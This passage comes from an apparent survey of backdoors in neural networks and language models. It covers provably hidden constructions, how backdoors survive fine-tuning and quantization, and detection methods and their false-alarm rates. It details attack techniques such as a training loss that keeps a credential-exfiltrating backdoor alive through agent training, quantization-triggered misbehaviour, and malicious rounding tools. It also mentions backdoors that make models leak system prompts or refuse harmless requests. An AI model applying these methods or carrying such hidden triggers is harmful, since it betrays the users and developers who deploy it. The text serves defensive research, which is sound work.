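*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by defining its own reference, a clean pretrained classifier with Gaussian noise added to some of the weights in its last layers. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus extra variation along secret directions, each with few non-zero entries. The trigger is a faint pattern computed to push the network's internal features along the first of these directions, and the altered layers pass the signal on to the attacker's chosen class.

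Telling the two versions apart amounts to sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly wider in some hidden, sparse direction. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used this problem for a network with one hidden layer. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if the problem is hard, the advantage of every efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider. The proof also requires that the noise be weak enough to leave the original classifier's answers unchanged on nearly all inputs. The guarantee is weaker than the one for random Fourier features, because the advantage may shrink slowly.

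The rest of their evidence is experimental. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged between 93.5% and 99.6% for three architectures, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On a set of traffic signs, it was between 60.8% and 75.0%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from the noisy reference.

The accuracy figures fit the guarantee less well. The backdoor reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. A tester who knew roughly what accuracy to expect could often distinguish the backdoored network from the one with only noise by measuring accuracy. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but it suggests that some of the tested networks are too small for the guarantee to mean much. The vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points,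 so this test would be much less useful for it.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no one would naturally produce the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a correct detector has to accept the noisy model because it gives the same answers as a clean one. The objection still has some force in practice, because publishers don't normally add noise to their last layers. A platform that could recognise the noise might reject both versions and lose very little.

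Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise in their own attack. They look for a direction inside the trained network that separates two classes, such as the class the attacker wants to disguise and the class it should be mistaken for. They stretch the weights along a sparse version of that direction and merge the change into the output layer. Any network that distinguishes the classes must already have such a direction, so the attacker only has to amplify it. The attack succeeded consistently on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with little loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model.

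The paper conjectures, without proof, that its backdoor is undetectable. It argues that a tester would have to distinguish between two unknown distributions of trained weights. This makes a good test harder to design but doesn't rule one out.

### Assumptions and the case of language models

The proofs differ in the models they cover and in what they take for granted.

| Construction | Models covered | Inspection it withstands | Assumption behind the hiding |
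| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Black-box | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | White-box | Lattice problems are hard |
| Collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks under the three constraints | White-box, with a small remaining advantage | None; lattice problems must be hard to stop outsiders from finding collisions |
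| Noise and sparse directions (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers | White-box, compared with a noisy reference | Sparse PCA detection is hard |

Nobody has proved the hardness assumptions. The assumption behind the signature check is about as safe as any in cryptography, since most of the field depends on it. Many people have tried to solve lattice problems, because the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on them. The proofs also describe what happens as keys and layers grow, so a buyer can't tell from them whether detection would take an hour or a century for a network of a given size.

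None of these white-box proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues hide the backdoor in random weights that stay fixed, whereas training changes a language model's initial random weights.

Eggen and colleagues describe two other lines of work that come closer. Kalavasis and colleagues use a cryptographic technique that makes a program unintelligible without changing what it does, and their result extends to language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the technique is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits in this construction, which ordinary language models do not. Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Nobody without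 the key can efficiently trigger the backdoor, even if they can see all the weights, but an inspector might still notice that the weights contain something unusual.

It is therefore an open question whether an attacker can provably hide the presence of a backdoor from someone who downloads a language model. Someone who can only query the model through a web service is in a worse position. The signature proof covers classifiers, but the idea should work for any model whose provider can add a signature check, and a prompt has far more room for a signature than a sticker on a stop sign does.

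## Whether a backdoor survives the victim's own changes

Once a supplier delivers a model, the victim can change its weights by fine-tuning it for a new task or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. If such changes usually removed backdoors, a malicious supplier would gain much less from being free to choose the weights.

Nearly half of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed fine-tune third-party models, so a backdoor in an uploaded model would often have to survive further training to work. Compression is also common, at least for language models. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which presents an attack on the compressed file format GGUF, describes quantization, a kind of compression, as the main method that makes large-scale sharing of these models possible.

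### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

Training changes a weight only if the change affects the loss on some example. The three groups of sticker neurons in Gu and colleagues' road-sign network output roughly zero on an ordinary picture, so small changes to the weights around them hardly alter the network's answer, and the gradient for those weights is close to zero. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures then has little reason to touch them. (In the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the gradient is exactly zero.)

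Most backdoors are less neatly separated from the rest of the network. Ordinary and triggered inputs share many weights, so training on one kind also affects the other. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a first-order approximation. Let L_bd be the loss on triggered inputs, which is small when the backdoor works, and let G_bd and G_clean be the gradients of L_bd and of the victim's own training loss. A fine-tuning step of size η subtracts η·G_clean from the weights, which gives

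L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η ⟨G_bd, G_clean⟩

The step leaves the backdoor unchanged if the inner product is zero and weakens it if the inner product is negative. If the inner product is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the victim's data contain no triggers. This approximation holds for one small step, but both gradients change over thousands of steps, so experiments are needed to find out what happens in practice.

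### From US to Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a backdoored network for US road signs. They simulated a user who downloads the network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which had five classes instead of three. The user gives the last layer five outputs and retrains the final, fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The earlier, convolutional layers, which detect shapes and patches of colour, stay unchanged. This was a popular way to adapt image networks at the time.

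The adapted network with the backdoor classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from a US model without a backdoor. A user who compared the two on these signs would have picked the backdoored one. When the signs carried the trigger sticker, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points to 61.6%, while the other network's fell by 2.5 points to 70.2%.

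This is a weaker attack than turning stop signs into speed limits, because Gu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. The sticker itself also caused some of the errors. On Swedish warning signs, it reduced the honest network's accuracy from 68.1% to 50.8%, a drop not much smaller than the backdoored network's, from 63.5% to 40.9%.

To strengthen the backdoor, BadNets multiplied the weights leading into the US network's three groups of sticker neurons by a factor k, then repeated the Swedish retraining for each value of k.

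| Factor k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The attacker gets most of the benefit from going from 1 to 10, which widens the gap by 8.3 points. This lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points, leaving the network only slightly below the honest one. Going from 10 to 100 widens the gap by another 7.0 points but lowers clean accuracy by a further 11.9 points, and a user would probably reject a network that poor.

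The sticker neurons sit in the last convolutional layer, which the user never retrained. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive in frozen layers, but it gives little evidence about what happens when users update every weight. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image networks, calls that the more realistic case and notes that fine-tuning every weight can weaken or erase a backdoor if the attacker took no precautions.

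### Language models after further training

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by input length by poisoning a set of programming examples. Once the input reached about 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. At 67 tokens, it did so every time. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

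Afterwards the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that started out clean, so accuracy on the new task would not have revealed the backdoor. It is a little surprising that the backdoor survived, because clean data can contain this trigger. Some of the news articles were probably long enough to set off the backdoor, and training on them taught the model to answer long inputs normally. A trigger that never occurs in the victim's data would not be counteracted in this way.

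Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested a longer sequence of training in October 2026. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models for programming, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the code a model is working on contains a certain comment, the model issues a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, trains the model into an agent that fixes software bugs. This training consists of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on 5,000 clean records of an agent at work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

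The table gives attack success rates, each measured on 100 triggered inputs. The ordinary backdoor worked on all 100 before the developer's training. For the hardened backdoor, the attacker prepared the model for that training.

| Model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
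| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but what remained is still a danger to an agent that reads many files. If the attacker's comment works in 7% of files and the outcomes are independent, placing it in ten files gives about an even chance that at least one works.

Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing in these tests. In a second test, with the comment near the start of the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 inputs this could easily be chance. The reward depends on whether the agent fixes the bug, and the trigger doesn't occur in the training tasks, so nothing penalises the backdoor. The reinforcement learning also used a step size one hundredth of that for fine-tuning and a twentieth as many steps,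 so the weights probably changed little, and larger or more steps might have had more effect. The effect of Hu and colleagues' pretraining poison changed just as little during a similar stage.

Planting the backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks the 30-billion-weight model solved from 101 to 20, out of 300. A developer who compared the supplier's copy with the public original on these tasks would surely notice the drop. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the attack, so the same comparison would not have exposed their backdoors.

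### How a supplier makes a backdoor last

According to the approximation above, a backdoor should last longer if its loss starts low and the victim's training doesn't raise it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues varied these two properties separately, as far as they could, in the 7-billion-weight model. Backdoors with the highest initial loss kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and those with the lowest kept up to 95%. At similar initial losses, a backdoor generally survived better when its gradient agreed more with the clean-training gradient.

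The hardened backdoor improves both properties. The attacker trains the model further on a loss with three parts:

λ₁ L_bd(θ) + λ₂ L_clean(θ − εĝ) + λ₃ L_clean(θ)

θ stands for the weights, and the factors λ set how much each part counts. The first part strengthens the backdoor, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. In the second part, ĝ is the direction in which the backdoor loss rises fastest, so θ − εĝ is a model with a slightly stronger backdoor. If that model also does better on clean data, clean training will tend to move the weights towards it. In the 7-billion-weight model, this changed the agreement between the two gradients from slightly negative to slightly positive.

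When the researchers left out the second part, the model issued the malicious command on 99% of inputs that had no trigger, and clean fine-tuning then removed the behaviour completely. The attacker needs examples of the same kind of work, but not the developer's own data. The attacker also needs control of the training, which a data supplier lacks.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the victim's training is less likely to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) search for trigger words whose poisoned examples have a gradient similar to that of clean ones, then plant the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. In one comparison, fine-tuning on clean film reviews reduced the success rate of a conventional trigger from 100% to 70%, while the optimised trigger stayed at 100%. The cosine similarity between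 the poisoned and clean gradients (1 means they point the same way) was 0.20 for the conventional trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one.

The first-order formula doesn't fully explain the conventional trigger's decline, since any positive similarity should help the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measure similarity only at the model's last layer, so their measure is probably a rough guide. Their method also matters for data outsourcing, because someone who sells fine-tuning data for a public model can search for a trigger on a copy of that model and leave the training to the victim.

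A supplier can even use the victim's fine-tuning to switch the bad behaviour on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning during training. The attacker adjusts the weights so that the model behaves normally when delivered but misbehaves after the simulated fine-tuning. Researchers have used this method to make models insert advertisements, refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, without knowing the victim's data. The success rate drops considerably when the victim's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. *Poison-then-Hide* does something similar for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other models to use. The attacker plants a backdoor, then suppresses it before release in a way that full fine-tuning reverses.

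### Backdoors that appear after compression

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16. In the simplest version, a tool picks a step size s and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

With s = 1, both 10.8 and 11.2 become 11. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model, and some may behave quite differently from it.

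An attacker can exploit this by first training a model that misbehaves. For each weight, the attacker then computes the interval of values that round to the same ŵ, from ŵ − s/2 to ŵ + s/2. Finally, the attacker trains the model on clean behaviour, and after every update moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. The published model behaves well, but when the victim quantizes it, every weight rounds to the same value as in the misbehaving model, so the misbehaviour returns.

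*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) showed that quantization can activate a dormant backdoor in image classifiers. The experiments used TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices. The networks ignored the trigger at 32 bits, but after the standard conversion to 8 bits, the attack success rate was close to 100%. Google's team confirmed that changes to the toolkit could not fix the problem, because it comes from quantizing a finished model in general.

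*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model confused friend and enemy in the test. After quantization to 8 or 4 bits, they swapped the two in 56% to 85% of cases. These models need no trigger in the input, so they have no backdoor in the strict sense, but they pose the same problem for a victim who tests one version and deploys another. The messages came from templates, which may have made the swaps easier to learn than in real communications.

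This attack depends on guessing which quantization method the victim will use. In a separate test, Dardini and colleagues prepared both models for 8-bit quantization and then quantized them with other methods. One model's success rate fell from 86% to between 5% and 6% under all three 4-bit methods. The other's fell from 84% to 5% under two of them but only to 46% under the third. Choosing a method the attacker did not expect can therefore weaken the attack, but not reliably.

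A more recent attack needs much less guessing. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, train a model to behave well as it is and badly after any of several changes:

L_benign(θ) + Σ λ_T · L_malicious(θ + δ_T)

Each δ_T simulates one kind of change T. Small random noise simulates quantization. Setting small weights to zero or dropping whole layers simulates pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. A third term simulates merging, in which a user combines the weights of two models. The attacker draws new values of δ_T at each step, so the model learns to respond to a wide range of changes.

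In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was backdoored to answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase, but only after the victim changed the model's weights. As released, it never did so. After 4-bit quantization by five different methods, it answered in Chinese on 78% to 96% of prompts with the phrase, and after merging on 94% to 97%. After pruning, the rate ranged from 8% to 96%, depending on the method. Without the phrase, at most 2% of answers were in Chinese. Across four models, three kinds of misbehaviour and 13 methods of changing the weights, the success rate exceeded 20% in 137 of 156 combinations.

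The attack lowered the Llama model's average benchmark score by about 9%, which a careful user might notice. Its success also depended on how the model was quantized. In a test where the model was supposed to mention a brand, one quantization method gave a success rate of 16% or 95%, depending on the sample texts the tool used to set its rounding. At 8 bits the rate was only 3%, probably because finer rounding changes the weights less.

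### The quantization tool as a third supplier

In all these attacks, the attacker supplies the model and relies on the quantization tool to round as expected. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious tool can plant a backdoor in a clean model through rounding alone. The attacker runs a quantization service or has tampered with a quantization library, and supplies neither the data nor the model. This makes the attack a form of what Gao and colleagues call code poisoning.

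A tool can round each weight down or up:

ŵ = s · (⌊w/s⌋ + R), where R is 0 or 1

Many honest tools choose the combination of rounded values that best preserves each layer's output on a small sample of the user's data, called calibration data, even if some weights don't go to the nearer value. The malicious tool adds a trigger to copies of this sample and looks for weights whose rounding strongly affects the backdoor but has little effect on ordinary accuracy. It rounds those weights to strengthen the backdoor and the rest to recover lost accuracy. No weight moves by more than one step s, but on VGG-16, a common image network, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy fell by 0.8%. Rounding to 4 bits lets the attacker change the weights more than rounding to 8 does, because each step is larger.

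If the quantization tool is malicious, the victim still has a clean full-precision model and can quantize it again with a tool it trusts. If the model supplier is malicious, quantizing with a trustworthy tool still activates the backdoor, and inspecting the full-precision model may reveal nothing.

### How much further training helps

New data helped most in the agent experiments. The first 3,000 updates left the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model with a 20% success rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues then trained for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the rate fell only to 17%. From about that point, another 800 updates on the same records left it at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model had never seen brought it down to 2%. After several passes through the same examples, a model fits them well, so more training on them doesn't change its weights much.

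The comparison isn't quite fair, because the run on new data was almost four times as long. The new records also came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, and the experiment did not establish that the agent still performed its task well afterwards. Even so, a victim who wants to weaken an unknown backdoor should probably prioritize training on varied new examples over more passes through the old ones.

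Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which weights the victim trains. Freezing layers saves money but preserves any backdoor inside them, as with the Swedish signs. Cui and colleagues found that methods that keep a model from forgetting its earlier tasks, such as freezing some weights or mixing in old data, also help a backdoor persist. Only a backdoor in the architecture survives training from scratch, but training from scratch removes most of the reason for downloading a model.

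No amount of training guarantees that a backdoor is gone, because the victim doesn't know the trigger and can measure removal only on a backdoor it planted itself as a test. A developer who ran this test with the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model would have seen its success rate fall from 100% to 20%. The hardened backdoor, with the same trigger and malicious command, still had a 74% success rate after the same training. When Zhan, Lyu and colleagues divided their data differently, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only to 40%. The optimised triggers of Cui and colleagues kept over 99% of their effect in the original experiments but 52% in this agent.

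A treatment that removes one backdoor may activate another. Ma and colleagues found in 2021 that adding a little random noise to the full-precision weights before quantization removes their dormant backdoor, presumably because the noise pushes weights out of the intervals the attack depends on. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues train their model to misbehave under this kind of noise, so the same treatment would probably activate their attack. In a preliminary experiment, they found that harmless fine-tuning can activate it too.

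## What the victim can check in each case

Fine-tuning and compression can weaken some backdoors unintentionally, but a victim can also look for them. How it can do so depends on what it has. In data outsourcing, the victim has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and can retrain as often as its budget allows. In model outsourcing, it has the finished weights and perhaps a little clean data. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes about 1% clean data, drawn from the same distribution as the training and test data.

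| Check | What it requires | Data outsourcing | Hired training | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training examples | The data that produced the model | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Reconstructing a trigger | The weights and some clean inputs | If the victim has clean data | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning and retraining | The weights and some clean inputs | If the victim has clean data | Yes | Yes |
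| Screening inputs at run time | The model's outputs or internal activity, and usually some clean inputs | If the victim has clean data | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating part of the training elsewhere | The training instructions and several providers | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Proof of correct training | An agreed specification and a cooperative trainer | Not needed | In principle | No |

Attackers who adapt to a known detector have defeated many of the published ones, so success rates against fixed attacks are best cases.

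### Filtering the training data

The standard way to filter a dataset is to look for examples with unusual internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces for an input. Suppose the camera firm has 5,000 pictures with the label "speed limit", and 50 of them are really stop signs with a sticker. With a method called Spectral Signatures, the firm would proceed as follows:

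1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the pictures with one label, compute their representations r₁ … r_n, and subtract the average r̄ from each.
3. Find the direction v along which these representations vary most.
4. Give each picture the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², which is large for pictures that lie far out in that direction.
5. Delete the pictures with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new network from scratch.

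This can work because the network has to recognise the sticker to give those 50 pictures their label, and recognising it usually shifts their representations. If poison makes up a share ε of a label's pictures and shifts them by a distance d, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. With ε = 1%, d must be about ten times the standard deviation of ordinary speed-limit signs for the poison to add as much variance as those signs already have. A few poisoned pictures can therefore go undetected unless their representations shift very far.

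A clean-label attacker usually has to supply a larger share of one class, about 40% in the larger of Yang and colleagues' experiments. That should make the extra variance easier to find, but the firm would have to delete thousands of pictures to remove the poison. If the poison made up more than half of the class, the genuine pictures would be the outliers.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a client who hires a trainer can't use such methods because the client can't be sure which data the trainer used.

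A firm that buys from several suppliers can also compare them. It could train a network on everything except supplier B's pictures, run it on those pictures, and inspect the ones where the network's prediction differs from B's label. A network trained without the poisoned pictures would probably classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign. But a network with 90% accuracy, like Gu and colleagues' honest baseline, would also misclassify about one in ten correctly labeled pictures. In a set of 50,000, the firm would have to sort through about 5,000 false positives to find a few dozen poisoned pictures. The comparison also misses clean-label poison, because those labels are correct.

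Retraining a small classifier after each suspicion takes little compute. But a developer who finds 250 suspicious documents after pretraining a large language model would have to repeat the whole run, so most of the filtering has to happen before training.

A victim who fine-tunes a language model on bought examples can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to detect poison triggered by a whole task, such as any request for a short poem, rather than by a particular word or phrase. The method gives both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and picks the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then collects full answers on those three and looks for a word or phrase that occurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The paper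 reports effective detection across 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms on clean ones.

The check doesn't need the training data, so the victim can also use it on a downloaded model if they can get the original model the uploader started from. The poisoned task must be among the 141 tasks, and the check probably misses an attack that works on only a fraction of answers.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

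Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that predates most work on language models, starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign should normally require many changed pixels, but a network with a sticker backdoor needs only a few. For each class t, the victim searches for the smallest change that sends every clean picture to that class:

minimise over m and p: Σ L(F_Θ((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ Σ|m|

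The pattern p is a candidate trigger, and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern covers the picture there. The first sum runs over the clean pictures x and is small when the model assigns them all to class t with the trigger applied. The second sum adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and λ balances the two sums.

The victim then compares the mask sizes. Suppose nine of ten classes need masks of size 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110, and the tenth needs only 20. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies that 6 by 1.48 to estimate the standard deviation, then divides each class's distance from the median by the result. The tenth class is 79 from the median, so it scores 79/8.9, or about 8.9. The usual threshold is 2, so the victim would conclude that the tenth class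 is probably an attacker's target, and would also have a rough picture of the trigger.

A threshold of 2 is fairly loose. Jia and colleagues explain that it corresponds to a 95% interval. If the sizes for clean classes followed a bell curve, 2.5% of them would fall below that interval, and the test would wrongly flag a clean ten-class model about 22% of the time. The victim would learn almost nothing from an outlier test on Gu and colleagues' US network, which had three classes.

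Neural Cleanse works reasonably well against small, fixed patches. Li and colleagues report that it tends to fail when the trigger differs from picture to picture or slightly warps the whole image, because then there is no small common patch. The method also doesn't work on language models, where the attacker's target can be any text and the trigger can be any sequence from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

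### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. The victim runs its clean pictures through the network, records each neuron's average activity, deletes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. The ideal targets are neurons like those in Gu and colleagues' network that respond to the trigger sticker but stay inactive on ordinary signs.

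However, neurons may be inactive for other reasons. If the victim's clean sample contains no signs in snow, the neurons that recognise snowy signs look as useless as those that recognise the sticker. Li and colleagues note that fine-pruning severely reduces accuracy when clean data is scarce, as it usually is in model outsourcing. Their own method instead trains the model to get the clean examples wrong until it has lost most of its ordinary ability, and the behaviour that remains is largely the backdoor. They found that this improved trigger reconstruction, input screening and pruning in tests on ten attacks on image models and six on text models.

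It is less clear what the victim should delete from a language model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features that detected the trigger most reliably were not always the ones that controlled the switch, so deleting a trigger detector may leave the behaviour in place. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

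Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, deleted the least active 1% of neurons from backdoored models without retraining them. Phi-2 still produced the attacker's exact text afterwards, but a Llama model no longer did.

### Screening inputs while the model runs

A victim who can't find a backdoor in advance can watch for its trigger. STRIP, another older method for image classifiers, blends each incoming picture with a number of clean pictures and classifies all the blends. For an ordinary stop sign, the blends get a variety of answers. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the sticker shows through in every blend and the answer is always "speed limit". STRIP measures the variety by the entropy of the outputs:

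H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. With ten classes, H is 3.3 when all are equally likely and 0 when one class has probability 1. An input is suspicious if its average H over the blends is low.

STRIP needs a few clean pictures and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights or training data, so it is one of the few checks available to someone who uses a model through a web service. It multiplies the computation for every classification by the number of blends, which may be too slow for a moving car. It can detect an attack only after the attacker presents the trigger, but the victim then has a copy of the trigger to analyze.

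A victim who has a language model's weights can get a stronger signal from its internal activity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to the activity inside a backdoored model. The probe scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%). The examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

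Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such techniques assume knowledge of the attacker's task or a set of prompts that activate the backdoor. Both descriptions may be fair, because a victim can fit a probe without the trigger but needs some triggered inputs to measure how well the probe works or to choose a sensible alarm threshold.

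### Scanning downloaded language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to find backdoors in a downloaded model without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Their scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poison especially well. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks its words. The outputs often contain pieces of the data that planted the backdoor.
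2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs, which cuts the search down from every possible phrase to a short list.
3. Place each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and score what happens inside the model. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention (in the technical sense of how much one word influences the processing of another), the output becomes less random, and the model's usual answer becomes improbable.
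4. Test the ten best candidates on further questions and raise an alarm if one of them changes the answers drastically.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves.

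The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate several kinds of backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence. The scanner needs the model's files and was built for triggers that are fixed phrases. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it has not been tried on models that also process images.

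Two small tests by others suggest where the memorisation idea fails. In one, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Those texts were short and all came from one setting, so this was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner.

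Tanveer tried a simplified version on two models. The one backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning leaked the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, and the one backdoored through edited weights never did. We would expect this, since editing the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Of the two kinds of supplier, only a model supplier can edit the weights.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

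A victim with no access to the weights can still test the model by prompting it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and feeds each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The study ran these loops from 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The loops exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 runs did so. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed one model.

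The result probably depends on how heavily the models were poisoned. A trigger and a malicious response appeared in 80% of the fine-tuning examples. When such a model receives its own output as a user message, it starts to write user messages like those in its training data, most of which contained triggers. One chain of outputs about Python drifted to a request for database credentials, which set off the backdoor. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the training data and that their method could perform much worse at those rates.

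Hasan and Hossain also recognised malicious answers by keywords, which a victim who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to guess. Two chains on a clean Llama model raised false alarms, one of them by mentioning surveillance cameras. Cutting the chains to four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but they found that cut-off from the same results.

Tanveer's scanner compares a model's weights with those of a trusted original if there is one, tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and searches the model's answers for requests to run programs or download files. It combines this evidence to label the model BACKDOORED, SUSPICIOUS or CLEAN. It labeled four of five backdoored models BACKDOORED and the fifth SUSPICIOUS, but it also labeled all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS.

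Harmless fine-tuning can produce weight anomalies nearly as large as those from poisoned fine-tuning. In one comparison, the largest anomaly was 14.6 standard deviations in a model backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning and 14.1 in a harmlessly fine-tuned one. Rare tokens also behave oddly in models without backdoors.

### What an alarm means when almost every model is clean

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. Nobody knows the true share, but it is presumably small. If the company treats SUSPICIOUS as an alarm, Tanveer's results imply that every model sets it off. Only 0.1% of the alarms are then correct, the same share the company would get by picking models at random.

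More generally, let p be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The stricter label does much better. It flagged four of the five backdoored models, so s is 80%, and none of the 17 clean ones. But 17 models are too few to show that f is zero. A scanner that wrongly flags 16% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 17. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

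| Share of clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
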